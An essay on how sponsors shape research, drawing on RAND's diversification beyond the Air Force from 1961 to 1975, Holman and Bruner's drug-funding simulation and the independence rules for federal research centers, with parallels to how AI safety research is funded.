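# Reducing funder influence on research: from RAND's new clients in the 1960s to the funding of AI safety

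## How money shapes research without orders from the funder

Most research organizations depend on money from a government agency, company, foundation or individual donor, and this sponsor usually has some interest in the results. Without giving orders, the sponsor can change what a whole field believes by choosing which questions to fund and whose contracts to renew, even if everyone involved behaves honestly. Since the Second World War, people have tried to reduce this influence by finding an institute more clients, making scientists disclose who pays them, pooling money from rival companies, and placing outside examiners inside the firms they examine.

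These remedies address sponsor dependence, which means that a research body could not easily survive if one sponsor, or a group of sponsors with the same interest, withdrew. An institute with five funders is still dependent if all five are oil companies, because a finding that offends one will probably offend the rest. The term is neutral, and the US government has built dependent institutes on purpose. These are the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run but have a long-term tie to an agency and special access to its data. Under the official 1984 definition, an FFRDC was expected to get at least 70 percent of its money from the government, usually with one agency predominating, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), written for Congress.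 In *Institutional Corruptions* (2012), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig keeps the phrase "improper institutional dependence" for the harmful kind, and his example is the US Congress's dependence on its funders.

### RAND and AI safety research

RAND, an American research institute, is the classic case. At the end of World War II, General H. H. "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some of the wartime scientists together. Civil service pay would not attract them, and the founders doubted that a university would want a highly classified project. So in March 1946 the Army Air Forces, soon to become the US Air Force, gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract to study intercontinental warfare. Arnold's son had married the daughter of the company's founder, Donald Douglas. Project RAND, short for "research and development", issued its first report, a design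 for a satellite, two months after the contract.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Douglas's competitors were soon suspicious of RAND because it was an advisory unit inside a rival firm, and Douglas came to feel that the government was denying it contracts to avoid the appearance of favoritism. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan the foundation guaranteed gave RAND $1 million to operate on, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The separation removed Douglas's stake in RAND's advice but left RAND with one client, the Air Force.

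AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), tests for dangerous abilities, methods of monitoring, and work on policy. Few funders pay for it. The frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, employ safety teams and also contribute to outside funds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one such fund of over $10 million, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Governments also pay for some work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest philanthropic funder. Separate funders can also share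 a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, became a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

### Six channels

A sponsor's interests can influence research in at least six ways. Most of the examples here come from *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which argues that technology companies now use methods familiar from the tobacco and oil industries.

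1. Choice of questions. Coca-Cola funded extensive research on the link between sedentary habits and obesity, a real link that also happens to draw attention away from sugar.
2. Choice of whom to fund or hire. Makers of heart drugs around 1980 sought out academic partners who already favored a quick and flattering measure of success.
3. Self-censorship. Scientists who get data through a social media company's official feed may hold back papers that use data collected without its permission, for fear of losing the feed.
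4. Control over publication. Technology companies generally require their scientists to get approval before publishing, and four Meta staff members have alleged that the company deleted evidence of risks to children from its research. (Meta's reply is that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.)
5. Control over access to data. In a large collaboration with academics, Meta had to approve every experimental design, which led the study's independent observer to call it "independence by permission".
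6. Punishment after an unwelcome result. The Air Force at first halved RAND's budget for 1961 after RAND failed to support its B-70 bomber.

Self-censorship leaves no record, so it is harder for an outsider to see than a canceled contract or a publication veto, which usually leaves a document. The other channels also encourage self-censorship. A sponsor that has publicly punished one institute may not have to do it again, because everyone else has seen what happened.

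### How honest researchers produce a skewed field

A funder can shape research by choosing whom to fund, without putting any pressure on the people chosen. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) reconstructs the best-documented example, a medical disaster. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s cardiologists hoped that drugs which suppressed the irregularity would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make matters worse, and the researchers around him judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead counted irregular beats, which gave an answer in days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

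Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. The industry convened a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, and the companies canceled his contracts. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were judging the drugs by counting beats. Then in 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Estimates of how many people they killed start in the tens of thousands. Yet the companies did not have to corrupt anyone. Morganroth had held the same views before they paid him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the error.

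Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to test whether selection alone could do this. Twenty scientists choose between no drug (A), which has a true success rate of 50 percent, and the drug (B), which has a true success rate of 45 percent. In each round, every scientist runs trials of whichever option looks better, then updates by Bayes's rule on their own results and those that colleagues share. Because methods differ, each scientist has personal success rates for A and B, drawn from normal distributions around the true rates with variance σ². Now and then a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of a remaining scientist, chosen with probability proportional to the number of trials that scientist runs.

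The company enters with a simple rule. It pays for *F* extra trials per round by any scientist for whom

*p*ᵢ(B) > *p*(B) + *T*,

that is, anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a threshold *T*. By construction, the payment changes no one's method or reasoning. Even so, the community becomes less likely to settle on the right answer, and the chance falls further as *F* grows. Flattering methods generate more of the shared data, and they also train more of the next generation. If σ² is zero the effect vanishes, because the company has nobody to pick out.

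In Holman and Bruner's simulation, adding a public funder that supported the most productive scientists made the community do worse, because company money had made many of those scientists productive. The community did better when the public funder ignored company-paid trials in judging productivity. Adding a sponsor therefore doesn't solve the problem if the new sponsor relies on a reputation that the original sponsor paid for. The simulation uses numbers Holman and Bruner chose, so it shows only that the mechanism can work, not how strong the effect is in any actual field.

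Social media research fits the pattern. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49 percent had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, though only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of support. Company ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, where harm from the product would be more likely to show. The same may be happening in AI safety. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corporate research as leaning toward alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems such as bias once a system is in use. Neither pattern proves that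 funding changed anyone's research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies shift scientists' priorities or pick scientists who already share theirs.

### Actual and apparent influence

Actual influence occurs when the sponsor's interest changes the research, such as its question, its method or how strongly it states its conclusion. Apparent influence is a reason for outsiders to suspect such a change, whether or not it occurred. In medicine, the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* separates the two by defining a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on professional judgment, so a person can have a conflict and still judge well.

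Actual influence matters because people act on the results, as the heart patients' doctors did, but apparent influence matters too, because sound advice is useless to a reader who does not believe it. Lessig (2013) counts the loss of public trust among the main ways in which a bad influence weakens an institution. Douglas's rivals needed no biased report to object to Project RAND, because it was based at Douglas. In AI safety, several of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigor and neutrality of company research. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds student fellowships at universities partly for that reason. Another interviewee, however, thought the AI safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia.

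A company-funded study may be excellent but widely distrusted, while a skewed one may appear unbiased. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records and found industry ties for 42 percent of the 227 articles on social media whose authors had declared no competing interests. A remedy that only improves appearances could leave readers worse off, since they would trust the research more while the skew remained.

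### Reasons to doubt that money is the cause

Sponsors often pay for research because they need to know the answer. An air force that relies on flattering advice may lose a war. The Office of Technology Assessment lists independent and unbiased analysis among the reasons the government created its research centers. In 1954 a RAND team told the Air Force to rethink where it based its bombers, recommending bases in the United States and refueling in the air. The Air Force took the advice, and RAND credits the study with saving it billions of dollars. Although this is RAND's own account, the episode shows an institute challenging the plans of its only major client, to the client's benefit.

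How widely this argument applies seems to depend on who suffers from a mistake. The Air Force would itself have suffered from badly placed bases. When the heart drugs failed, it was patients who suffered, and the makers had much less reason to look for the failure. The B-70 fits neither case neatly, because the advice threatened a program that the sponsor already wanted. A large organization can want accurate advice in general and still resent a particular piece of it.

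Grantees may also agree with their funder because they already shared its beliefs. A donor who fears a catastrophe from AI will tend to fund people who entered the field with the same fear, and they would agree with the donor even without the money. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences*, a paper in the philosophy of science, goes further and argues that when industry funding damages research, it does so through mechanisms that can bias any research, whoever pays, so the label "industry bias" explains nothing. This is largely right for a single study, and a good reason to examine its methods before its funding. The argument is weaker as a defense of a whole field. Morganroth was sincere and not to blame, but companies tilted cardiology by choosing which sincere people to support, and inspecting any one paper would not have revealed that. Twenty grantees who agree with their funder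 may likewise all be sincere and still not provide twenty independent confirmations of its view.

### Three tests for a remedy

Agreement between a research body and its sponsor thus settles little. For any attempt to reduce influence, three questions are more useful:

1. Did the body survive a finding that its sponsor disliked?
2. Did its findings change relative to a fair comparison?
3. Did the range of questions it studies widen?

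An organization's survival is the easiest outcome to check, but also the easiest to misread. In 1961 the Army wanted to remove Ellis Johnson as director of its Operations Research Office (ORO), which Johns Hopkins University ran under contract. The Army and ORO had long disagreed about the office's purpose. Many of the researchers wanted to study every aspect of war, while the Army mostly wanted help with logistics and supply. The university refused to remove Johnson, so the two sides ended the contract and the Army set up the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC). A senior staff member joked that the initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate". RAC took over ORO's staff, research program, equipment and leases, and salaries stayed the same, so a count of surviving organizations would have shown little more than a change of name.

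Survival can also be misleading evidence for other reasons. An organization that censors itself survives because it never produces unwelcome findings, and a sponsor may tolerate one unfavorable report but move its money elsewhere over the following years. Losing official status does not prove that an organization was punished, either. Most of the Defense Department research centers that lost theirs continued in some other form.

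A measured change in findings is stronger evidence because it bears on the research itself. The studies being compared have to address the same question. For instance, researchers have compared company-funded drug trials with other trials of similar treatments and repeatedly found that the company-funded ones report better results. An even better test is to change who pays for some researchers, chosen at random, and leave the rest alone. Without random choice, a gap between the groups may reflect whom the sponsor selected. That selection still influences the field, but we would learn little from it about how a new payment rule would affect a given researcher.

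Checking whether an institute studies a wider range of questions can reveal funder influence that the other two tests can miss, since an institute may report candidly but only on the few subjects its sponsor cares about. New subjects count for more when they come from self-initiated research, which the institute chooses itself and pays for from reserves or money set aside for the purpose, than when a new sponsor ordered them. RAND got an early chance at wider work in 1952, when the Ford Foundation expanded its loan so that the institute could diversify its research, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable.

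## RAND takes on clients beyond the Air Force, 1961 to 1975

The Ford Foundation's loan gave RAND some room to choose its own subjects in the 1950s, but the Air Force still paid for nearly all of its work. "We were an Air Force resource," Frank Stanton recalled in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006). Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, chaired RAND's board for much of the 1960s. Over about fifteen years RAND found other clients, first elsewhere in the Pentagon and then in civilian government. By 1975, nearly half of its professional hours went into non-defense work. Client diversification, or taking work or money from more sponsors so that no single one is decisive, is the obvious remedy for sponsor dependence. It helped RAND survive, but it is harder to say whether it made RAND more candid.

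### The B-70 bomber

The Air Force tried to halve RAND's budget for 1961, to $7 million, over the B-70, a very fast long-range bomber. RAND's failure to support the plane had particularly annoyed some people in the Air Force, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which relies heavily here on a 1966 study of RAND by the political scientist Bruce Smith. The money was restored before the Defense Department's budget went to Congress, but the attempted cut began a long and difficult period between RAND and its sponsor.

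The reason the money came back can only be inferred. In March 1962 Robert McNamara (1962), the Secretary of Defense, told an off-the-record meeting that the Air Force had been the bomber's only consistent supporter. Neither the president's science advisers nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff as a body had ever fully backed it. McNamara was then fighting Congress over the plane and had good reason to make the Air Force look isolated, but it does seem to have been isolated. RAND had therefore offended the Air Force on a question where the Air Force's own superiors had doubts. If RAND had opposed a weapon that the whole department wanted, the cut might well have lasted.

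The Air Force had grievances with RAND before the one over the bomber. As early as 1952, an Air Force study criticized RAND for keeping its distance from real weapons development. RAND would not do analysis that might help a particular manufacturer win a contract, because comparing firms' proposals would have brought back the trouble it had left Douglas to escape. The Aerospace Corporation and MITRE, nonprofits that later helped the Air Force manage its weapons projects, did such work routinely. So some of the Air Force's coolness toward RAND was the ordinary dissatisfaction of a customer who wanted a different service. RAND conceded in its official 25-year history that the Air Force had found it unresponsive.

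### Working for the Secretary of Defense

McNamara wanted the military to get more for its money, and RAND had methods for doing that. A whole department at RAND worked on a new budgeting system for the Pentagon, and in August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the rest of the federal government to adopt it. In a 1966 profile of RAND, *Time* magazine credited RAND alumni with setting off McNamara's management revolution. To illustrate the method, *Time* said analysts would consider an Air Force request for planes in light of everything from the cost to taxpayers to the amount of aluminum available.

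The Air Force understandably disliked this. It had given RAND access to its plans and intelligence as its own adviser, and now RAND was also advising the office that decided whether the Air Force would get its planes. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Air Force felt that RAND's extensive work for the Secretary's office and others had compromised a "unique lawyer-client relationship".

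RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), lists among the founding principles that analysts would work closely with the Air Force but remain independent of it. A lawyer, by contrast, owes a client loyalty as well as good advice. Still, the complaint describes a real drawback of taking on other clients. People in an organization share awkward information with analysts partly because they expect no rival to benefit from it, and every new client makes that expectation less reasonable.

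### Remedy or result?

RAND's staff peaked at about 1,100 in 1963, by the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, and perhaps 900 of them worked on Air Force projects. Ten years later RAND employed about 1,000 people, and only about 400 did Air Force work. The Air Force's share had dropped from roughly four fifths to two fifths, while RAND as a whole had shrunk by less than a tenth. (*Time* put the staff at nearly 1,200 in 1966, so the peak may have come later and been a little higher.)

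For the first few years, the new clients were mostly other parts of the Pentagon. When Franklin Collbohm, who had run RAND from the beginning, announced his retirement in 1966, *Time* reported that he had put 95 percent of RAND's effort into military research. By then RAND had several sponsors, and their quarrels over bombers and budgets gave it some room to disagree with any one of them. But the sponsors still had a great deal in common, including the war they were all fighting in Vietnam.

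The larger change came when RAND's board voted to end its exclusively military focus and move into research on social welfare. According to a summary of the historian David Jardini's research in the grants database Grantome, the vote took place on July 14, 1966, and RAND quickly found money from a wide range of public and private institutions. Collbohm's successor, Henry Rowen, had worked at the Pentagon and then the Bureau of the Budget. He told *Time* that public policy needed much better analysis and that RAND could supply it. By 1975, nondefense work made up 46 percent of RAND's professional hours, compared with 37 percent at MITRE.

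Between 1963 and 1973, the number of RAND staff on Air Force projects fell by about 500, while the number on all other projects rose by about 400. The new work therefore seems to have replaced Air Force work more than it expanded RAND. RAND today describes the change as bringing its empirical and nonpartisan way of working to urgent domestic problems, which is accurate but incomplete.

RAND's diversification seems to have reinforced itself. Each contract with another part of the Pentagon gave the Air Force a further reason to pull back, and as it pulled back, more people at RAND needed other work. The dates do not fit the idea that RAND diversified to protect itself from another B-70. Two years after the budget scare, four fifths of the staff still worked for the Air Force. When the board finally voted, the Air Force had already begun a pullback that lasted from roughly 1965 to 1972, and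 RAND's work for McNamara's office had helped cause it.

The government also did some pushing. From 1967 Congress enforced a ceiling on spending at the federal research centers, and because the ceilings lagged behind inflation, the centers had to shed staff or look elsewhere. In 1969 Melvin Laird, who was then Secretary of Defense, encouraged them to do more civilian work, although he did not mean to reduce their defense money. RAND was hardly escaping from its sponsor by doing what the Secretary of Defense had asked. (The Pentagon later changed its mind about mixing the two kinds of work, and in 1976 decided to separate RAND's Air Force research into a center of its own.)

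So RAND diversified mostly because it was losing Air Force support, and diversifying contributed to further losses. Whatever the motive, having more clients could still have reduced funder influence. The Pentagon officials who reviewed the centers in 1976 reported that those with other clients had coped well with the ceilings, though critics accused these centers of poaching.

### A year's costs in the bank

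Stanton wanted a different kind of protection. He asked the Pentagon to pay slightly more than each job cost so that RAND could save the difference. As he recalled for Columbia University Libraries, he wanted enough money to run the organization "for a solid year" without any government funding. He thought very bright people would inevitably offend the military or Congress sooner or later. He was also, by his own account, cocky enough to think that if the government cut RAND off it would relent, and he wanted savings to cover the gap. More or less the same thing had happened in 1961, but the government restored the money before RAND had to do without it.

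Stanton also wanted the savings to pay for self-initiated research, meaning a few studies that RAND could do without first clearing them with the Air Force. RAND normally discussed its ideas with the Air Force, so that the Air Force would know what it was paying for. Money spent on self-initiated research would no longer be available for the other purpose of the savings.

A reserve and a spread of clients strengthen each other. Suppose an institute has annual costs *C* and a reserve *R*, and a sponsor that supplies a share *s* of its income withdraws. If the other sponsors keep paying and the institute cuts nothing, the reserve lasts

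*R* / (*sC*) years.

With Stanton's full year in reserve, *R* equals *C* and the reserve lasts 1/*s* years. If RAND's staff figures are a rough guide to its income, the reserve would have covered the loss of the Air Force for about 15 months in 1963 and two and a half years in 1973. It would have run out sooner if other sponsors had left at the same time. If every defense client had left in 1975, when defense took 54 percent of the hours, the reserve would have lasted about 22 months.

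Such a reserve takes a long time to build. A 5 percent surcharge, for example, would take 20 years to cover one year's costs, provided nobody spent any of it. It is also awkward because the sponsor has to pay to insure its adviser against the sponsor itself. Several of the federal research centers charged fees above cost for purposes like Stanton's, and critics attacked the fees as improper for a nonprofit, even though the procurement rules explicitly allowed them. Stanton remembered that RAND did have such a fund. He dated his efforts to Harold Brown's time as Secretary of the Air Force, which began in 1965, so RAND was still seeking a reserve several years after the scare over the B-70.

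### Was RAND a captive of the Air Force?

Stanton could not recall the Air Force ever forbidding a study that RAND had proposed. If anything, he remembered RAND refusing work that the Air Force wanted but that did not much interest RAND. This is some evidence of RAND's freedom, since as chairman he would probably have heard about an outright ban. He would have been less likely to hear about studies that researchers decided against, or that managers talked them out of, before they were proposed.

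Carl Builder, an analyst who had been at RAND for 27 years, thought that this did happen. He wrote in *Project AIR FORCE*, a volume RAND published to celebrate its partnership with the Air Force, that people with radical ideas had to get past skeptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could begin arguing with the Air Force. He thought some of the managers' worry about challenging clients was justified.

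RAND and the Air Force were also in close contact. In another part of his Columbia University Libraries interview, Stanton said that the Air Force's most senior people met with RAND's board from time to time, and that promising young officers lived in Santa Monica and worked on the studies. He saw this closeness as something RAND had to accept to have influence. Without attention at the top, he said, nobody would have acted on anything RAND wrote.

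Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known nuclear strategist, criticized it more harshly. He left in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, and in interviews he worried that RAND was losing its vitality and becoming a captive of its client. He said RAND had become the "loyal opposition", while he was the disloyal one. Kahn was setting up a competitor and had reason to disparage his old employer. The Air Force had also tried to halve RAND's budget for disagreeing with it, which is evidence against his claim that RAND was becoming a captive.

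The phrase "loyal opposition" does fit the evidence, though. A loyal opposition argues about which bomber to buy but accepts that the Air Force should be the one buying it. RAND often quarreled with the Air Force over questions like where to base the bombers or whether a particular plane was worth the money. These quarrels could be fierce, but they left a good deal undisputed. Kahn's institute was also a federal research center for part of the 1960s.

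Builder's examples do not suggest that RAND's work for the Air Force grew bolder after the 1960s, as it might have if new clients had freed RAND to speak its mind. In the 1970s RAND researchers promoted pilotless aircraft to a service run by pilots, and in the 1980s they told the nuclear bomber command that precise conventional weapons could take over many of its targets. Neither idea was welcome, but RAND's advice on bomber bases had also been unwelcome in the 1950s, when the Air Force was very nearly its only client. Builder chose these cases because they did RAND credit, so they show only that candor was possible both before and after RAND took on other clients.

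### What happened to the Army's institutes

In 1961 the Army got rid of Ellis Johnson, the director of the Operations Research Office, by replacing the whole office. Johns Hopkins University, which ran the office, could protect him only by giving it up. The Air Force could not easily have replaced RAND in the same way.

RAND, by contrast, was an independent corporation with its own board. Its charter let the Ford Foundation decide where its assets would go if it dissolved. The Air Force could cut RAND's funding but could not take it over and install new management. The Air Force seems to have learned from this, because when it set up the Aerospace Corporation in 1960, it insisted that the new corporation's assets return to the government if it dissolved. RAND had this protection long before it had a second large client, so diversification cannot fully explain its survival.

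Diversification probably did matter later. The office's successor, the Research Analysis Corporation, lasted about a decade. Although people joked that it had been founded to "relax and cooperate", the Army reduced its support, told the corporation that it would no longer be a federal research center, and offered to take part of the staff into government. The corporation sold itself to a private company instead. In January 1973 the Army set up its own agency to do the analysis, which the Office of Technology Assessment takes to imply that the Army no longer cared whether its advisers were independent.

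In those same years the Air Force halved its participation in RAND. RAND lost a tenth of its staff but carried on, because by then about 600 of its people were working for other clients. There are so few institutes to compare, and RAND was so much more famous than the rest, that nobody can say how much of the difference between them was due to RAND's other clients, but the difference is what one would expect if those clients mattered a lot.

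### The Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project

Survival is worth little if an institute tells its remaining clients what they want to hear. RAND's most important project in Vietnam is a good test of whether RAND did this, because one of the new clients commissioned it and two successive RAND teams reached opposite conclusions. Mai Elliott, an interviewer on the project, later wrote a history of RAND's part in the war. *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) reviews the book and retells its main episodes. RAND commissioned Elliott's history, and she had to rely on people's memories because much of the internal correspondence had vanished in a "file-clearing effort".

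In late 1963 Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official who would later run RAND, set aside money for a small study of the insurgents in South Vietnam, whom Americans called the Viet Cong. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, sponsored it. McNamara wanted to know who the insurgents were and what motivated them. RAND gave the job to Joseph Zasloff, an academic with long experience of the country. His first paper, which he wrote in Washington, repeated the accepted view that the Communists in Hanoi directed the whole insurgency.

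Then Zasloff and a colleague, John Donnell, interviewed prisoners in Vietnam and came away with a different picture. The core of the insurgency turned out to be men in their thirties who had lived through the war against the French and believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. They effectively governed much of the countryside. Peasants were angry at the violence, especially the use of air power, which seemed to be driving people to join the Viet Cong.

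The American command in Saigon heard the findings in December 1964 and mostly refused to believe them. David Morell, the staff officer who worked with the RAND team, was sure that his superiors would have stopped the study at the start if they had known what it would find. In Washington, McNaughton listened in silence. Rowen remembered telling him that they had signed up with "the side that's going to lose this war", and McNaughton agreed. RAND circulated the report inside the government in March 1965, the month the first American ground troops landed, but it had no effect.

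Up to this point the new client had served RAND rather well. A civilian office in the Pentagon had paid for a study that the generals would have stopped, and it did not punish RAND for the result. But the office had no use for the study, and some of RAND's senior people concluded that they had to produce something "actionable" to stay relevant. Zasloff and Donnell had asked what made the Viet Cong fight. Guy Pauker, who oversaw many of the research projects, suggested going back to the interviews to find out what the Viet Cong feared.

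Several researchers avoided the new project, but Leon Gouré was glad to take it on. He was a specialist on the Soviet Union whose alarming reports about Soviet civil defense had delighted the Air Force. After a quick trip to Vietnam and a skim through the interviews, he concluded that the Viet Cong feared American air power most. Some months later he reported that the evidence contained no case of a Vietnamese who had joined the insurgency directly because bombing or shelling had hurt civilians. RAND's budget for research on Vietnam quickly rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force.

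McNaughton's international security office at the Pentagon sponsored both the Zasloff study, with its bad news, and the Gouré study, with its good news. The title page of Gouré, Russo and Scott's *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (1975), which RAND first issued in 1966, lists that office and the Advanced Research Projects Agency as sponsors. The contrast between the studies would fit the theory of diversification better if the Zasloff study had come from a new client and the Gouré study from the old one. RAND's own people had changed the question and the person in charge between the two studies.

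Nobody seems to have told Gouré what to find. Colleagues accused him of slanting his results to please the government, especially the Air Force, but he may have believed his results. The episode resembles that of the heart drugs, where companies funded doctors who already favored the measure that made the drugs look good, though Gouré was chosen first and the money followed. Having several clients did not protect RAND, because they all wanted to win the war and bombing was one of the few things they knew how to increase.

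RAND eventually made the correction itself. Researchers who knew the interviews protested that Gouré was misreading them, and RAND brought in another analyst, Konrad Kellen, to review the evidence. In September 1966 Kellen asked Gouré whether anyone could guarantee that bombed villagers would not join the Viet Cong. Gus Shubert, whom RAND sent to inspect the Saigon office, found the staff demoralized and the research methods shabby. RAND pulled Gouré out of Vietnam in April 1967. By then he had spent about two years briefing McNamara, Congress and the press, and White House speechwriters had used his results. Decades later, Shubert said he still shook with anger at having been unable to control Gouré.

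Internal review could also hold a paper back. In 1966 David Mozingo wrote a paper that anticipated North Vietnam's capacity to launch an offensive in the South, and RAND's reviewers kept circulating it until he decided that they did not want it to get out. RAND released it after the Tet offensive of 1968, when it made the institute look prescient. Clients could choose what to publicize. In 1970, one month after RAND issued a report predicting a bloodbath if the Communists won, the Pentagon declassified it and gave it to the press. Critics inside RAND thought the report's reasoning was deeply flawed.

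However, RAND kept paying people whose work was unwelcome. Gerald Hickey annoyed powerful officials in 1962 with a report criticizing the strategic hamlets, the fortified villages into which the South Vietnamese government was moving peasants, but he stayed on RAND's payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher. In 1971 the military command barred David Elliott, Mai Elliott's husband, from returning to Vietnam for a new round of interviews, and members of the White House staff pressed the command until it let him in. He reported that military operations had devastated the countryside. As with the B-70, one part of the government had overruled another to RAND's benefit, so having several clients helped RAND when they disagreed.

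People at RAND still feared losing Air Force money after the Air Force had ceased to be its dominant client. In October 1969 six RAND researchers published a letter calling for the United States to leave Vietnam. Most of their colleagues were furious, and some told them that RAND's relationship to the government was like a lawyer's to a client. Four colleagues published a reply, though they had done considerably less work on Vietnam than the six. Perhaps the worst charge was that the six had endangered RAND's funding from the Air Force. RAND's staff had peaked six years earlier, and its board had voted three years earlier to look for work beyond the military.

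### New York City

RAND's most ambitious civilian client was New York City. WNYC's *Mayor Lindsay Announces Partnership with Rand Corporation* (2000) is an archive recording of the press conference at which Mayor John Lindsay announced the arrangement. Lindsay was vague about what RAND would do, mentioning communications, information systems and long-range planning. Rowen, by then RAND's president, spoke of an "indefinite" commitment. The arrangement somewhat resembled RAND's original agreement with the Air Force, which also gave it a broad mandate, a long horizon and a good deal of trust.

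RAND's partnership with New York City became the New York City-RAND Institute, whose head, Peter Szanton, described the "novel arrangements" for making it permanent. Szanton (1972), in *Analysis and Urban Government*, also reviewed several years of studies and their effects. For RAND, this was diversification at its most successful, because a city government shares few interests with an air force. But the institute itself depended on the city much as RAND had depended on the Air Force, and the city was less patient and much less solvent. The institute did not survive the city's fiscal crisis of the mid-1970s, while RAND did, since it had plenty of other clients by then. Having many clients protected RAND as a whole but did little for the people working on any one contract.

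The institute's most disputed work was on the fire service. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, largely blame the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s on cuts in fire service that the institute and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, both epidemiologists, obtained the institute's reports in 1973 and have campaigned against them ever since, calling the science behind them flimsy. The South Bronx was also losing landlords, tenants and jobs in those years, so separating the effect of closing a fire station from everything else would take a careful comparison of neighborhoods.

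Even if the Wallaces are right about the damage, that does not show that the city distorted the analysis, since independent research can also be bad. Suspicion is still reasonable, because a city short of money has a use for a study that finds it can manage with fewer fire companies, and the people who lose their homes if the study is wrong did not commission it. Likewise, the Vietnamese villagers whom Gouré reported on had not commissioned his research but stood to suffer if it was wrong.

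## Independence rules for federally funded research centers

RAND became less dependent on the Air Force by finding other clients. The US government's rules for keeping its research centers independent do nearly the opposite, barring a center from most other work, especially for industry. In exchange, the sponsor promises steady support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017), twelve agencies sponsored 42 centers that year. In 2015 the centers received $11.1 billion, or 8.6 percent of federal spending on research and development.

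### From the Bell Report to the purchasing rules

Many of the early conflicts of interest involved companies that advised the Air Force and also wanted to sell to it. Douglas and RAND were the first case. In 1954 the Air Force hired the Ramo Wooldridge Corporation to oversee the engineering of its intercontinental missile, and gave the division that did this work access to government plans and other firms' confidential data. Four years later Ramo Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, which supplied parts to aircraft makers, and became TRW. Ramo Wooldridge's contract kept it out of the hardware business, but Thompson had no similar restriction. A House subcommittee recommended turning the division into a nonprofit like RAND. TRW refused to give up the division, so in 1960 the Air Force arranged for a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which took three quarters of its staff from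 there.

Companies complained that the nonprofits were untaxed and subsidized competitors. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy appointed a committee under David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, to examine how the government contracted for research. The Bell Report, published in April 1962, mentioned the research centers only in passing. It concluded that nonprofits, "if strongly led", could offer "a degree of independence, both from Government and from the commercial market". The committee thus recognized that both government and commercial interests could influence research, but it relied on little besides strong leaders to keep nonprofits independent of government.

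The government took almost three decades to turn this into regulation. In November 1967 the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated the science agencies, gave the centers their present name and first official definition. The Office of Technology Assessment calls that definition more descriptive than prescriptive, since it fitted most existing centers and also some organizations that were not centers. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued a government-wide policy letter, and in 1990 the letter's principles entered the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, as section 35.017.

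Under the 1984 letter, new centers also lacked the protection against takeover that RAND's charter gave it. If a new center dissolved, its assets, which could include its cash reserves, had to go back to the government.

### The text in force in 2026

There are currently two versions of the rules. The older one, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, is still formally in force. But the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* directs contracting officers at the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, to use a revised text starting February 1, 2026. The revision is part of an overhaul of the entire regulation, which agencies adopted in parts before the formal rulemaking began. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* lists the part on research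 centers among the proposals.

For the centers, the new text, published on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, mostly changes the wording. The older version states that it is "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with companies. Under the newer one, a center must not do so. The main requirements are these:

| Rule | Influence it should block |
|---|---|
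| A center may not compete with companies for federal contracts, except the contract to run a center | Shading advice to win business, or using rivals' confidential data against them |
| No manufacturing in quantity unless Congress authorizes it | Recommending what the center itself would sell |
| No organizational conflicts of interest | Any other stake of the center's own, such as a parent company that builds aircraft |
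| Full disclosure of the center's affairs to its sponsor | Hidden ties to companies or other clients |
| Reasonable continuity in the sponsor's support | Sudden cuts, including cuts that punish an unwelcome result |
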